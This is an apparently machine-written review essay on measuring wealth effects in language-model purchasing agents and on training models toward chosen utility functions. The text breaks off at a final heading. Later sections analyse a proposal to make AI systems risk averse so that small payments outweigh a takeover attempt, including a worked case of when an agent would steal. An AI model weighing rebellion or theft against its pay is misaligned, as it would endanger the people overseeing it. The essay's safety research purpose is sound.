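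About two thirds of all the students passed the quasilinear test at the 5% level, and 40% passed at the stricter 1% level. Passing at the 5% level required only 13 of a student's 20 choices (65%) to be consistent with quasilinearity. A pass shows that the student did better than chance, but it doesn't tightly limit the size of any wealth effect.

The stakes were also small. Castillo and Freer note that studies of lottery wins and large subsidies find income effects, and suggest that quasilinearity may be reasonable only for small changes in income. The experiment is therefore a useful benchmark for a model choosing between small payments, but not for one whose endowment grows 81-fold. Castillo and Freer also cite Allen and Rehbeck's analysis of shop purchases, which found that quasilinearity failed for individual shoppers but described their combined purchases well.

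### The size of a violation and the chance of passing

Lanier and colleagues measure the size of a violation in money. Suppose a trader supplies the agent that spends half its money, selling it 5 units at a price of 1 and 10 units at a price of 2, for a total of 25 credits. The trader can buy the same 15 units for 20 credits, by buying 10 when the price is 1 and 5 when it is 2, and make a profit of 5 credits. The total money pump is the largest profit a trader could make by rearranging purchases in this way. Lanier and colleagues prove that it equals the least value, in money, that a quasilinear agent could have wasted by making the same purchases as the observed agent. Dividing it by total spending gives 5/25, or 20%, which is easier to compare across experiments.

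This agent consistently maximises a utility function with a wealth effect, so it is not making mistakes, even though the money pump has been described as a measure of irrationality. To distinguish a wealth effect from inconsistency, the experimenter can look at cycles in which the endowment never changes. If an agent often buys more at a higher price with the same endowment, its choices are probably inconsistent. If it buys more at a higher price only when its endowment is larger, a wealth effect is the more likely explanation.

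The money pump is never negative and inconsistent choices can only increase it, so even a quasilinear agent will have a positive one if it makes occasional errors. The experimenter should simulate a quasilinear agent that makes errors as often as the model does, and compare its money pump with the model's. Outdated prices can also create violations. Lanier and colleagues analyse a quasilinear consumer who responds to an earlier price instead of the current one, and a language model might do the same if both prices appeared in the same conversation.

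The usual measure of GARP violations is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), the largest share of every budget that the experimenter can count when comparing baskets without finding a violation. The shopper with the apples and pears has a CCEI of 0.8, because each rejected basket cost $4 out of a budget of $5. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) interprets one minus the index as the share of the budget that an agent may lose through inconsistent choices. Andrews notes that the CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a rejected basket costs exactly as much as the chosen one. Drawing prices at random from a continuous range makes such ties almost impossible and also prevents the equal prices that hide wealth effects.

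A test with few observations is easy to pass by luck. If an agent picks a different quantity of one good at random each time, it passes cyclical monotonicity only if the quantities fall as the price rises. The chance is 1 in 2 with two prices, 1 in 24 with four and 1 in 720 with six. The experimenter should also simulate agents with wealth effects of various sizes, because an agent with a modest wealth effect may pass a test that random choosers nearly always fail. An agent that always buys the same quantity will pass every time, as the 11 students did, so the results should include how much the purchases varied.

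### Tests of language models

The best-known GARP results for language models date from 2023. In a study described by Andrews, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four areas: risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four, higher than that of people in similar experiments. But the tests used only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, and people do much worse on harder versions. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 154 people each chose from 50 budgets with three goods. Only 20 satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI was 0.870.

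Later studies found that scores depend on the test's setup, but they disagree about the effect of personas. Andrews reports that Wen (2025) greatly reduced GARP compliance by giving models roles such as "economist". *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) summarises another 2025 study, in which personas changed the models' preferences but had little effect on their consistency. Smaller models in that study were less consistent when each conversation contained only one exchange. The sample protocol starts a new conversation for every choice, so experimenters who use it should expect more violations from small models.

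By 2026, the evidence was more mixed. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility but far fewer when models used more tokens for reasoning. Buchanan and Foster found that models respond coherently to economic content but also react to irrelevant features of the question. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) concludes that language models do not fully meet the usual criteria for rationality, partly because their outputs are inconsistent.

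Two other papers from 2026 use GARP without testing a language model's own choices. Andrews proposes generating many budget problems and using one minus the CCEI to evaluate or train models, but does not run the test. Aguiar and Kashaev fine-tuned Chronos-2, a model that forecasts time series, on simulated shoppers who satisfy GARP. Its errors fell by 31% in predicting real people's next purchase and by 17% to 18% over longer periods. This shows that GARP helps forecast human demand, but not that Chronos-2 has preferences.

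None of this work tested quasilinearity, and a high GARP score can't replace such a test. In a typical GARP experiment, the agent divides its whole budget between goods, so the results don't show how much money it would give up for them. Deb and colleagues point out that a shopper who unexpectedly inherits a fortune should still satisfy GARP in her choices among groceries, even if she now spends far more on them. GPT-3.5's near-perfect score was therefore compatible with a wealth effect of any size.

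Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, argues that these tests are useful for diagnosing a particular trained system, but are not evidence that a language model has a stable utility function of the kind economists use to measure welfare. The results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices. Andrews adds that many different utility functions can explain the same finite set of purchases.

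The objection limits how far a result generalises, but the test is still useful to a principal who wants an agent for a particular negotiation. The principal needs to know how one version of the model behaves with one set of instructions, and can repeat the test when either changes. Andrews recommends describing each problem in several ways and counting any contradictions between the answers as violations. In a test for quasilinearity, the experimenter should report those contradictions separately. An agent that refuses to buy at 27 credits under one wording but buys at 41 under another, with the same endowment, has failed cyclical monotonicity without showing any wealth effect.

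## Telling a wealth effect from a reaction to the prompt

If a model pays more when it has more money, the cause may not be a wealth effect. A larger balance in the prompt gives the agent more to spend, but it may also change the character the model plays, its assumptions about the user, or the value it assigns to a credit. Several research teams have described the model, or the person it plays or serves, as richer or poorer. The models usually responded strongly, but none of these experiments changed only the agent's money.

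### Shoppers with different incomes

Israeli, Brand and Ngwe (2023), in *Using GPT for Market Research*, had the early model text-davinci-003 answer as a laptop shopper with an annual income of either $50,000 or $120,000. The shopper could buy a Surface laptop at $750 to $1,250, buy a MacBook Air at $999, or buy nothing. The model's sensitivity to price depended on the income.

In *Using LLMs for Market Research*, the same researchers (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2025) later surveyed 302 people in the United States about laptops and compared their answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to similar choices, with the customer's income in the prompt.

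| | People under $50,000 | People over $150,000 | GPT-3.5 under $50,000 | GPT-3.5 over $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose not to buy | 49% | 47% | 95% | 34% |
| WTP for more memory | $17.80 | $19.40 | −$4.40 | $99.60 |
| WTP for a MacBook over a Surface | $12.50 | $225.60 | −$2.60 | $722.52 |

GPT-3.5 greatly exaggerated the effect of income. The two largest figures are hard to interpret, because the statistical model fitted to the richest customers' answers implied that they preferred higher prices. The refusal rates don't have this problem and show the same exaggeration. Richer people were willing to pay more for the MacBook, and GPT-3.5 got that order right, but it gave the same order for memory and storage, where people's WTP varied little with income.

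Brand and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the human answers, labelled with each person's income and gender. Its WTP moved closer to the human average, but it still failed to reproduce the differences between groups. Both models are old, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about current models.

### Investors and gamblers

In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave three models a questionnaire that the broker Charles Schwab uses to classify investors. They asked each model to suppose it was a person with below average, average or above average wealth, and ran the questionnaire 100 times for each description. Higher scores mean more tolerance for risk.

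| Description in the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Average wealth | 19.2 | 17.0 | 18.5 |
| Above average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |
| "Individual investor", no wealth given | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| "Risk-averse" | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |

Calling the investor poor lowered the score about as much as calling the investor risk averse. But two of the five questions behind the score are about how much the investor knows about investing and which assets the investor has owned. All three models changed their answers to both questions when the stated wealth changed, so the richer investor in their answers also had a different financial background. The questions also came one after another in the same conversation, so a claim to know a lot about investing could have influenced later answers.

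*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) found the opposite pattern in a gambling experiment. GPT-4.1 played a simulated slot machine as a rich, middle-income or poor person. In each of up to 50 rounds, the model chose how much to bet or walked away. One machine paid out half the time, another paid out 35% of the time, and a third became more generous after losses. Each persona played 50 sessions on each machine.

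| Persona | Starting balance | Goal in the prompt | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk | 1.1 |
| Middle-income | $500 | Achieve steady growth while managing risk | 7.8 |
| Poor | $50 | Take calculated risks to improve its finances | 37.4 |

The rich persona usually left without betting. The poor one bet an average of $6.74 per round, or about 13% of its starting balance. However, the prompts had told the rich persona to avoid risk and the poor one to take it. Dubedy argues that the results go beyond the instructions, because no prompt asked for sessions 34 times as long. The length of the sessions does show a strong reaction, but GPT-4.1 could have been reacting to the balance, the goal or the label "poor". Dubedy acknowledges that the balances differ by a factor of 200 and suggests testing levels in between. Combining every balance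 with every goal would help more, because some agents would then have $10,000 and an instruction to take risks. Even then, the results would describe gambles, which don't determine what an agent would pay for a good.

### Travellers with different budgets

The hotel study by Reusens and colleagues does measure WTP. They gave each model 240 choices between two rooms that differed in price, view, floor and other features. In some versions, they described the user as a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible. In others, the user was on a business trip, and the company, which was paying for everything, wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. The table shows WTP in Hong Kong dollars for access to the hotel club, along with figures from an earlier survey of people.

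| Description of the user | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Student | −190 | 160 | always took the cheaper room | 411 (leisure travellers) |
| Business traveller | 9,746 | 12,730 | 92,562 | 513 (business travellers) |

Business travellers in the survey would pay about 25% more than leisure travellers. GPT-4o's estimated willingness to pay was about 80 times as high for business travellers as for students. Room prices ran from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200, a difference of at most HK$1,600. The HK$92,562 estimate for Gemini is far outside the range of the data and shows only that price had almost no influence on its choices.

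Neither description isolates wealth. The student description includes an instruction to save money, and Llama and GPT-4o followed it by taking the cheaper room more than 95% of the time. The business description changes who pays. If the room costs the user nothing, even a quasilinear agent that cares only about the user should take the better room at any price.

Reusens and colleagues also showed the models examples of the user's past bookings, without mentioning wealth. After three examples in which the user took the more expensive room, WTP for club access was 6.4 times the original figure for Llama, 8.5 times for GPT-4o and about 10 times for Gemini. Three examples in which the user took the cheaper room lowered it in all three models. But a single, clear-cut example of the cheaper choice raised GPT-4o's WTP for every feature except the minibar. A history of expensive bookings could mean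 that the user is rich or that the user likes comfort, and the model could also be imitating the prices in the examples.

### The missing direct test

Changing a few words in a prompt can have unintended effects. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) reports that prompts meant to make a simulated investor more risk averse also activate unrelated concepts inside the model, which can distort its economic reasoning. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) notes that changing a price in a prompt can also change how the model fills in details the prompt leaves out, so it calls its own measure a "prompt-conditional price equivalent" instead of WTP.

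Reactions to the prompt can be large. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in an online shop. Changes in product order, ratings, prices and persuasive messages shifted people's choices by 4 to 10 percentage points and some models' choices by more than 90 points. When Reusens and colleagues shortened the description of the hotel club, WTP for it fell by about half. A twofold change in WTP across the sample protocol's 81-fold range of endowments is an elasticity of about 0.16, roughly three times the margin of 0.05 used earlier. Even a small difference in wording between endowments could therefore produce a false wealth effect.

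The cleanest experiment would change only the money an agent can spend and measure its WTP for a fixed good. Non-exhaustive searches up to October 2026 found no such study. Alexander and Kling come close, since they changed only the income of a household that the model was advising and measured support for the same water policy, but the model itself had no money to spend.

Three other experiments vary an amount of money without testing for a wealth effect:

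- In *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), buyer agents with private budgets of $50 to $500 shop for headphones. The budget represents the buyer's maximum WTP, so an agent that spends more with a larger budget is following its instructions.
- *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offers models a series of contracts and estimates their utility at different levels of accumulated profit. The money is the model's own winnings, but the contracts are gambles on whether it will succeed at a task.
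- *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) has models divide a sum with another player who has no say, and varies both the amount and the unit. Most models kept about half whatever the sum. The amount they gave away therefore rose in proportion to their endowment, but a norm of equal sharing explains this as well as a wealth effect does.

Until someone runs the direct test, a rise in WTP with the endowment has at least six possible explanations besides a wealth effect. Each can be checked with a small change to the sample protocol, in which an agent buys records with credits from its user's account. Suppose the agent would pay 20 credits with the smallest balance, 1,150, and 40 with the largest, 93,150.

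### Playing a rich or poor person

A model that sees a large balance may act like a wealthy customer. Its explanations may mention a lifestyle or a tight budget that the prompt never described. Exaggerated behavior is another sign that the model is reacting to the prompt. For example, GPT-3.5 refused to buy a laptop in 95% of cases for customers with low incomes.

One control assigns the extra wealth to another customer. The experimenter keeps the user's balance at 1,150 credits and states in the prompt that the other customer's account, which the agent cannot use, holds 1,150 credits in some trials and 93,150 in others. If WTP still rises from 20 to 40, mentioning the wealth is enough to cause the increase, without any change in the agent's spending power.

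This control can miss a model that acts rich only when the money is its own. The experimenter can therefore also assign the model a character, such as a frugal student or a wealthy retiree, and test every character with every balance. If WTP depends on the character and hardly changes with the balance, role-play is the better explanation.

A model may have no attitude to money apart from the characters it plays. In that case, the experimenter should test it in the role its principal will give it, using the deployed agent's system prompt.

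### Anchoring on a large number

People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this anchoring. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) cites several studies that found anchoring in language models as well. An agent that has just read "93,150" might state a higher price than one that has read "1,150", whatever the numbers refer to.

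To test for anchoring, the experimenter can fix the balance at 10,350 credits and put the other numbers somewhere irrelevant, for example "Order number 93,150". If the order number affects WTP as much as the balance does, the apparent wealth effect is probably anchoring. If it has no effect, anchoring is still possible, because a sum of money may influence a model more than an order number does. The bystander's balance is a closer comparison because it is also in credits. A model that responds to the bystander's balance but not to the order number is reacting to something more specific than a large number.

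Stated prices are probably more vulnerable to reactions to the prompt than yes/no choices are, because a yes/no choice doesn't require the model to produce a number. A wealth effect that appears only in stated prices is therefore suspect.

### Confusion about units

A model might read 93,150 credits as $93,150 when they are worth only $931.50. It could also make the more reasonable mistake of inferring from a large balance that each credit buys little, as a visitor would in a country where ordinary people carry millions in banknotes. It may then offer more credits, particularly if the prompt doesn't give their value.

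The control is to multiply every amount by 100 and divide the value of each unit by 100. The user's 1,150 credits become 115,000 points worth a hundredth of a cent each, and a record that cost 27 credits costs 2,700 points. The real values are unchanged, so an agent that would have paid 20 credits should now pay 2,000 points. If it pays more than that, the larger numbers are increasing what it will pay. If it still offers about 20 points, it is ignoring the units.

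Quasilinear agents and agents with a real wealth effect both pass this test. An agent that always spends 2% of its balance would pay 23 credits if the balance is given in credits, or 2,300 points if it is given in points, and the two amounts are worth the same. The test can therefore detect confusion about units without removing the effect the experimenter wants to measure.

Existing evidence suggests the problem depends on the model. When Reusens and colleagues converted the hotel prices from Hong Kong dollars to US dollars, most estimates stayed broadly similar, but GPT-4o's WTP for club access became more extreme. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, the share Gemini kept varied sharply with the amount and the unit, and Gemini became more generous as the sum grew.

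### Copying people's attitudes to a currency

Models can also pick up an attitude to a currency from descriptions of how people treat it. Yechiam and Tarabeih told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which always exchange one for one. In half the sessions, they added that people had preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, and so on. In the other half, they swapped the names. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability.

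The lottery is always worth 10, whichever currency it pays. When the sure amount was also 10, the models followed people's taste in 37.5% of sessions, taking the sure amount in the favoured currency but not in the other. They did the same in 17% of sessions when the sure amount was 5, even though taking it meant giving up half the value.

In a second experiment, people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone would do this if the two currencies were worth the same, so the choice isn't evidence that people prefer Tenits. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o inferred in every session that people preferred Tenits.

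The study did not vary the endowment, but its result matters for any test that uses a familiar kind of money. People may spend reward points freely and hold on to their savings, and a model may copy both habits. Copying a habit would usually raise or lower WTP at every endowment. It would look like a wealth effect if the habit depended on the balance, for instance if the model had read that people splurge once they have collected a lot of points.

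The experimenter can run the test in two invented currencies, each worth one cent per unit to the user. The prompt could state that people with large balances spend the first currency freely but save the second. If the agent's WTP rises with its balance only in the first currency, it is copying the description. In the main test, the experimenter can reduce this copying by leaving out all descriptions of human behaviour and giving the money an unfamiliar name.

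### Serving a principal whose values depend on wealth

An agent may pay more for a rich user because that is what the user would want. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* treats shopping agents as proxies for consumers whose choices depend partly on their income. If Alexander and Kling's models favoured higher taxes for a household with $200,000 than for one with $35,000, they may have been giving good advice. The wealth effect would then be the user's, and an agent that didn't show it would represent the user badly.

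The experimenter can separate the two by varying the user's savings and the agent's spending account independently. Suppose the user has $2 million in savings and the account holds either $11.50 or $931.50, the protocol's smallest and largest endowments. The difference is less than 0.05% of the user's wealth, so it should barely change what the user would want to pay. An agent that offers 20 credits from the small account and 40 from the large one is not basing its offers on the user's wealth. If its offers rise with the user's savings but stay the same for both accounts, it is more likely to be serving the user faithfully.

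The experimenter could also vary who keeps the unspent money by assigning it to a firm, a charity or the model itself. Mikaelson and colleagues similarly varied what the tokens in their gambles were for and who benefited.

In the protocol's control trials, the prompt states that a correct answer is worth 43 credits to the user. If WTP stays at 43 at every balance in those trials but rises with the balance in the main test, the rise probably comes from how the agent values the answer when it hasn't been told the value. These trials can't show whether the agent was guessing the user's wishes or applying an attitude of its own, because a stated value replaces both. They do suggest that the principal can fix the problem by telling the agent what the good is worth.

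### Recognising a textbook test

A prompt that gives a balance, a price and two options labelled A and B looks like an economics experiment. A model might recognise it as one and give the answer it associates with the theory. That could create a wealth effect, because in textbooks people buy more of most goods as they get richer. It could also hide one, if the model applies the rule that a rational buyer should compare only value and price.

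Dubedy faced this problem with the slot machines. The results resembled the predictions of prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses. GPT-4.1 might have absorbed this behaviour from human writing, or been completing a stereotype of rich and poor people. Dubedy concludes that the two explanations are hard to distinguish from the data.

Yechiam and Tarabeih showed that a research paper's abstract can change a model's choices. They gave models the abstract of one of three reviews of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and then offered them gambles. Without an abstract, GPT-4o weighed losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains. The figure rose to 1.79 after an abstract that reported strong loss aversion in people, and fell to 1.04 after one that reported almost none. Qwen's figures after the same two abstracts were 1.17 and 1.05.

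This is limited evidence that models recognise tests by themselves. The researchers supplied the abstracts and told the models to answer using only the information in them, so GPT-4o may have been following that instruction. But the experiment does suggest a control. Before the purchase, the experimenter can add a passage stating that willingness to pay rises with wealth, or one stating that it should not, without telling the agent to follow it. If the passages produce different wealth elasticities, the agent's behaviour depends heavily on which theory it was shown.

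A second control is to hide the test in ordinary work. The agent could spend an hour compiling a report, see its balance only in the output of an accounting tool, and come across a single offer to buy a record. If WTP depends on the balance when the test is presented on its own but not when it is hidden in the work, the model may have recognised the test in the first case. Or it may have overlooked the balance in the second, so the experimenter should ask the agent for its balance after it responds to the offer. Reasoning that uses terms such as "wealth effect" or "rational agent" also suggests recognition, but the absence of such terms is only weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test.

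### Comparing the results of the controls

The controls don't require the full protocol. If the experimenter collects 60 stated prices at the smallest balance and 60 at the largest, and the logarithms of the prices have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the elasticity is

0.4 × √(2/60)/ln 81 ≈ 0.017,

provided the answers are independent. The experimenter should compare elasticities directly, because one can be statistically significant and another not even when they are almost equal. In the running example, the elasticity for the agent's own balance is 0.16. Suppose the elasticity for the order number is 0.05. The difference is 0.11, with a standard error of about 0.024 and a 90% interval from 0.07 to 0.15. Anchoring could then account for part of the increase in WTP but probably not all of it.

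Several explanations may be true at once, so the patterns in the table are only starting points. Unless otherwise noted, the experimenter changes one thing at a time and keeps the good the same.

| What changes the agent's WTP | Most likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| None of the changes, though it buys less often at higher prices | Nearly quasilinear preferences | Whether the agent can report its balance |
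| Only the balance it can spend | A wealth effect | Whether the result holds for other goods and wordings |
| Its own balance, a bystander's balance and an order number, all by similar amounts | Anchoring | Whether yes/no choices show the same effect |
| Its own balance and a bystander's, but not an order number | Role-play, or a belief that credits are cheap | Whether the effect survives when the prompt states what a credit is worth |
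| Multiplying all amounts by 100 while their total value stays the same | Confusion about units | Whether the effect disappears when all amounts are in dollars |
| The character it plays, with little effect from the balance | Role-play | How it behaves under the system prompt it will actually use |
| A description of how people use the currency | Copied attitudes | Whether the effect disappears without the description |
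| The user's savings, but not the balance it can spend | Service to the principal | Whether WTP is constant when the user states a value |
| Its balance in a bare test, but not during ordinary work | Recognition of the test | Whether it noticed the balance while working |

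## Training a model toward a chosen utility of money

If an agent has a wealth effect that its principal doesn't want, further training might remove it. Several research teams have trained language models toward a chosen utility of money, with some success. They all used gambles, though, and an agent's choices between gambles over money don't determine what it will pay for a good.

### Fine-tuning toward a known target

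Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose between investment portfolios according to a utility function they had picked in advance:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²).

Here μ is a portfolio's average return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation of the return, and β sets the level of risk aversion. They trained one version of the model with β = 0.0001, which is nearly risk neutral, and another with β = 0.0045. The two targets can rank the same portfolios differently. With β = 0.0001, a portfolio with an average return of 12% and a standard deviation of 40% scores 11.8, while one with an average return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10% scores 6.0. With β = 0.0045, the safer portfolio scores higher, by 5.4 to 4.2.

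For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the log-odds that an agent with the target utility would choose option A over option B. Training then reduced the squared difference between this value and the model's own log-odds, so the model learned how strongly to prefer an option as well as which one. They tested both versions on pairs left out of training.

| Target β | Estimated β after training | Standard error |
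|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

The untrained model's β was about 0.009, so both versions moved most of the way to their targets. Buchanan and Foster write that each target lies within the 95% confidence interval, but the targets are about 4.3 and 3.5 of their reported standard errors from the estimates. The misses are still small in practice, at 13% of the smaller target, which is close to zero, and 1.3% of the larger one.

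Training nearly eliminated the model's tendency to favour one of two identical options. It had a mixed effect on how much adding a clearly worse third option changed the odds between the first two. On an index where 1 means no change, the score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 with the nearly risk-neutral target but fell to 0.80 with the more risk-averse one. The model answered with a single token, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained preference would hold if the model reasoned in writing before answering.

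Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, propose a more general procedure. It starts by surveying the person or company that will use the model and fitting a utility function to their answers. The function is then used to label choices between thousands of randomly generated lotteries, and the model is trained on those labels. They compared this with prompts telling the model to be cautious or bold, and with examples placed in the prompt. The prompts moved models in the right direction but gave little control over how far, and the examples had unstable effects. Training on the labelled choices was the most stable and effective method.

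Training for other purposes can also change a model's risk attitudes. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and found that tuning them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk averse. A developer who trains a model toward a chosen utility of money should therefore measure it again after any later training.

### The proposal to make AI systems risk averse

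Many payment schemes assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to an agent however many dollars it has. Thornley and MacAskill (2026) argue in *Risk-Averse AIs* that developers should instead aim for AI systems that treat money, computing power and other resources as having diminishing marginal utility, in case the systems turn out to have unintended goals.

Such a system might be willing to cooperate in return for payment. Suppose it believes that a rebellion would have a 50% chance of capturing all the world's resources. If its utility is linear in resources, humans would have to offer it more than half of everything. Now suppose its utility is 1 − exp(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. This can never exceed 1, so a rebellion that leaves it with nothing if it fails is worth at most 0.5. Even if the system thinks there is only a 51% chance that humans will pay what they promise,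 an offer of x dollars is enough when

0.51(1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which requires about $394. With future payments discounted at 10% a year, that is a wage of roughly 10 cents a day. The linear utility that makes side payments simple would also make this kind of agent extremely expensive to pay off.

The proposal has a drawback if the agent handles someone else's money, because that person (the principal) may want it to maximise expected profit. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the principal can design the agent's pay to offset its caution, as hedge funds do with their traders. For example, the principal could pay the agent −100 ln(1 − Y/2,000) dollars when the profit is Y dollars. A profit of $500 would then earn the agent $28.77 and a profit of $1,000 would earn it $69.31, so the agent would be indifferent between a sure profit of $500 and a 50% chance of $1,000, just as a risk-neutral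 principal would be.

A risk-averse agent might also stop working hard once it had some money. Thornley and MacAskill answer that a curved utility function describes only choices between gambles, and that developers could probably train an agent to work equally hard whether it has $10 or $1,000. They are right that the curve alone doesn't determine how hard the agent works. But the training they propose would remove a wealth effect on how much pay the agent requires to work, which is a separate goal from making it risk-averse.

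Other objections are that teaching AI systems to care about resources could be dangerous, and that paying them could be too. Thornley and MacAskill respond that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire resources, so shaping this motive may be easier than preventing it. They also argue that the payments would be too small to help much with a takeover. They concede that the method won't restrain a system that is nearly certain a rebellion would succeed. They advise against combining strong risk aversion with a goal of maximising human welfare, since such a system might refuse a very useful instruction because it slightly raised the chance of disaster.

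Too much risk aversion would cause a different problem, because an agent might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. An agent with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 would cooperate, but one with a coefficient of 0.1 would steal.

### Why CARA is the target

Thornley and MacAskill recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), partly because it makes correct answers easy to identify. The exponential agent described earlier has CARA utility, so its endowment doesn't affect its choices between money gambles. A trainer can therefore label the right choice without knowing how much money the agent has, how much it expects to earn, or whether it counts money held by other copies of itself as its own. With constant relative risk aversion, the trainer would need to know all of this. Linear utility has the same advantage, so ease of labelling is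 a reason to prefer CARA to other kinds of risk aversion but not to risk neutrality.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* works through an example with a utility of −exp(−0.01x) for winning x dollars and a 50% chance of $100. Winning has a utility of −exp(−1), or −0.368, and winning nothing has a utility of −1. The average is −0.684. The certainty equivalent is therefore

c = −100 ln 0.684 ≈ 38.

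The agent takes the gamble if the alternative is a sure $37 and refuses it if the alternative is a sure $39.

This utility function flattens quickly. A 10% chance of $100,000 has an expected value of $10,000, but the agent values it at only about $10.50. It values a 50% chance of a prize of any size at no more than about $69 (−100 ln 0.5), which is why such small payments could compete with the possible gains from rebellion. Few principals would want a purchasing agent to value the principals' profits this way.

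### Whether trained risk aversion generalises

Developers can't train a system on real opportunities to take over the world, so the proposal depends on the system learning the right attitude to enormous gambles from small ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026). They trained the model on low-stakes gambles, then offered it choices between a safer "cooperate" option and a riskier one at astronomical stakes. Before this training, the model cooperated about 2% of the time.

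| Method | What the training changes | Cooperation at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns to reproduce 1,000 worked answers | About 70% |
| Tie training | As above, but 300 of the questions have two or more equally good answers | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | The model learns to favour the CARA answer in 600 pairs of answers | 52% |
| Activation steering | The researchers adjust the model's internal activations as it runs | 39% |

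The risk aversion carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in models of other sizes and from other developers. But even with the best methods, the model refused to cooperate about 30% of the time, and they conclude that this is too unreliable for a safeguard.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, published in September 2026, builds on their benchmark but does not train on its questions. Its researchers wrote a "constitution", a short first-person description of a risk-averse agent with CARA utility and a coefficient of 0.01. One copy of a model had this text in its prompt and acted as the teacher. A second copy, without the text, answered 960 open-ended questions about decisions in areas such as household finance and charitable grants, and was trained to answer more as the teacher would have. The researchers tried twelve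 versions of the constitution on two Qwen and two Gemma models.

On the original benchmark, the Gemma models nearly matched their teachers, while the Qwen models improved much less. The order reversed when the researchers changed the format, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words or making the model act through a software tool. The best Qwen students then chose the CARA option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained by the methods of Zhang and colleagues. On Gemma, those methods did as well as character training or better. Comparing the best of twelve students with a single model per method may make character training look somewhat better than it is.

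Statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than procedures for handling particular situations. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, although the constitution contained no instruction to do so.

These experiments are better evidence that training can change the direction of a model's risk attitude than that it can set the exact degree. In one medium-stakes question, the first option is an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000. The second is a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000. An agent with the target utility prefers the first, but so would a model that avoided the larger chance of a loss. The trained Gemma-4-31B was too cautious on every gamble close to the target agent's point of indifference. A margin of 0.05 on the wealth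 elasticity would require much finer control than this.

### Where the good enters the utility function

Even perfect CARA training would not guarantee a constant WTP. Suppose the agent's utility is −exp(−am) without a good and v − exp(−am) with it. Its WTP, p, solves

v − exp(−a(m − p)) = −exp(−am),

which gives

p = (1/a) ln(1 + v exp(am)).

With a = 0.01 and v = 0.1, the agent would pay about 24 at an endowment of 100 and 55 at an endowment of 200. The next table compares this agent with one that adds the good's value to its money inside the exponent, so its utility with the good is −exp(−a(24 + m)).

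| Endowment | WTP, value added outside the exponent | WTP, value added inside the exponent | Certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of 100, for both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 24 | 38 |
| 200 | 55 | 24 | 38 |
| 400 | 187 | 24 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 770 | 24 | 38 |

The first agent's wealth effect is extreme. At high endowments, it would spend all but about 230 on the good, because money beyond that adds so little to its utility. Yet the two agents make the same choices between money gambles, with or without the good, so training only on such gambles could produce either agent.

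The same distinction applies to effort. Suppose a task lowers the first agent's utility by 0.1. With $100, the agent would ask for about $32 to do the task, and with $200, about $134. Above roughly $230, no payment would be enough, because even unlimited money could not raise its utility by 0.1. If the cost of the task were inside the exponent, the agent would ask for the same payment at every endowment. To make an agent work equally hard when it is rich, a developer would therefore have to train its choices between work and money directly.

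Training for linear utility leaves a similar gap. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* includes, as a control, a risk-neutral constitution under which every extra unit of resources has the same value. A model could follow this constitution's rule for gambles perfectly and still behave like the multiplicative agent described earlier, which is neutral about money gambles but pays a fixed share of its endowment for a good.

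### What a training set for quasilinear preferences needs

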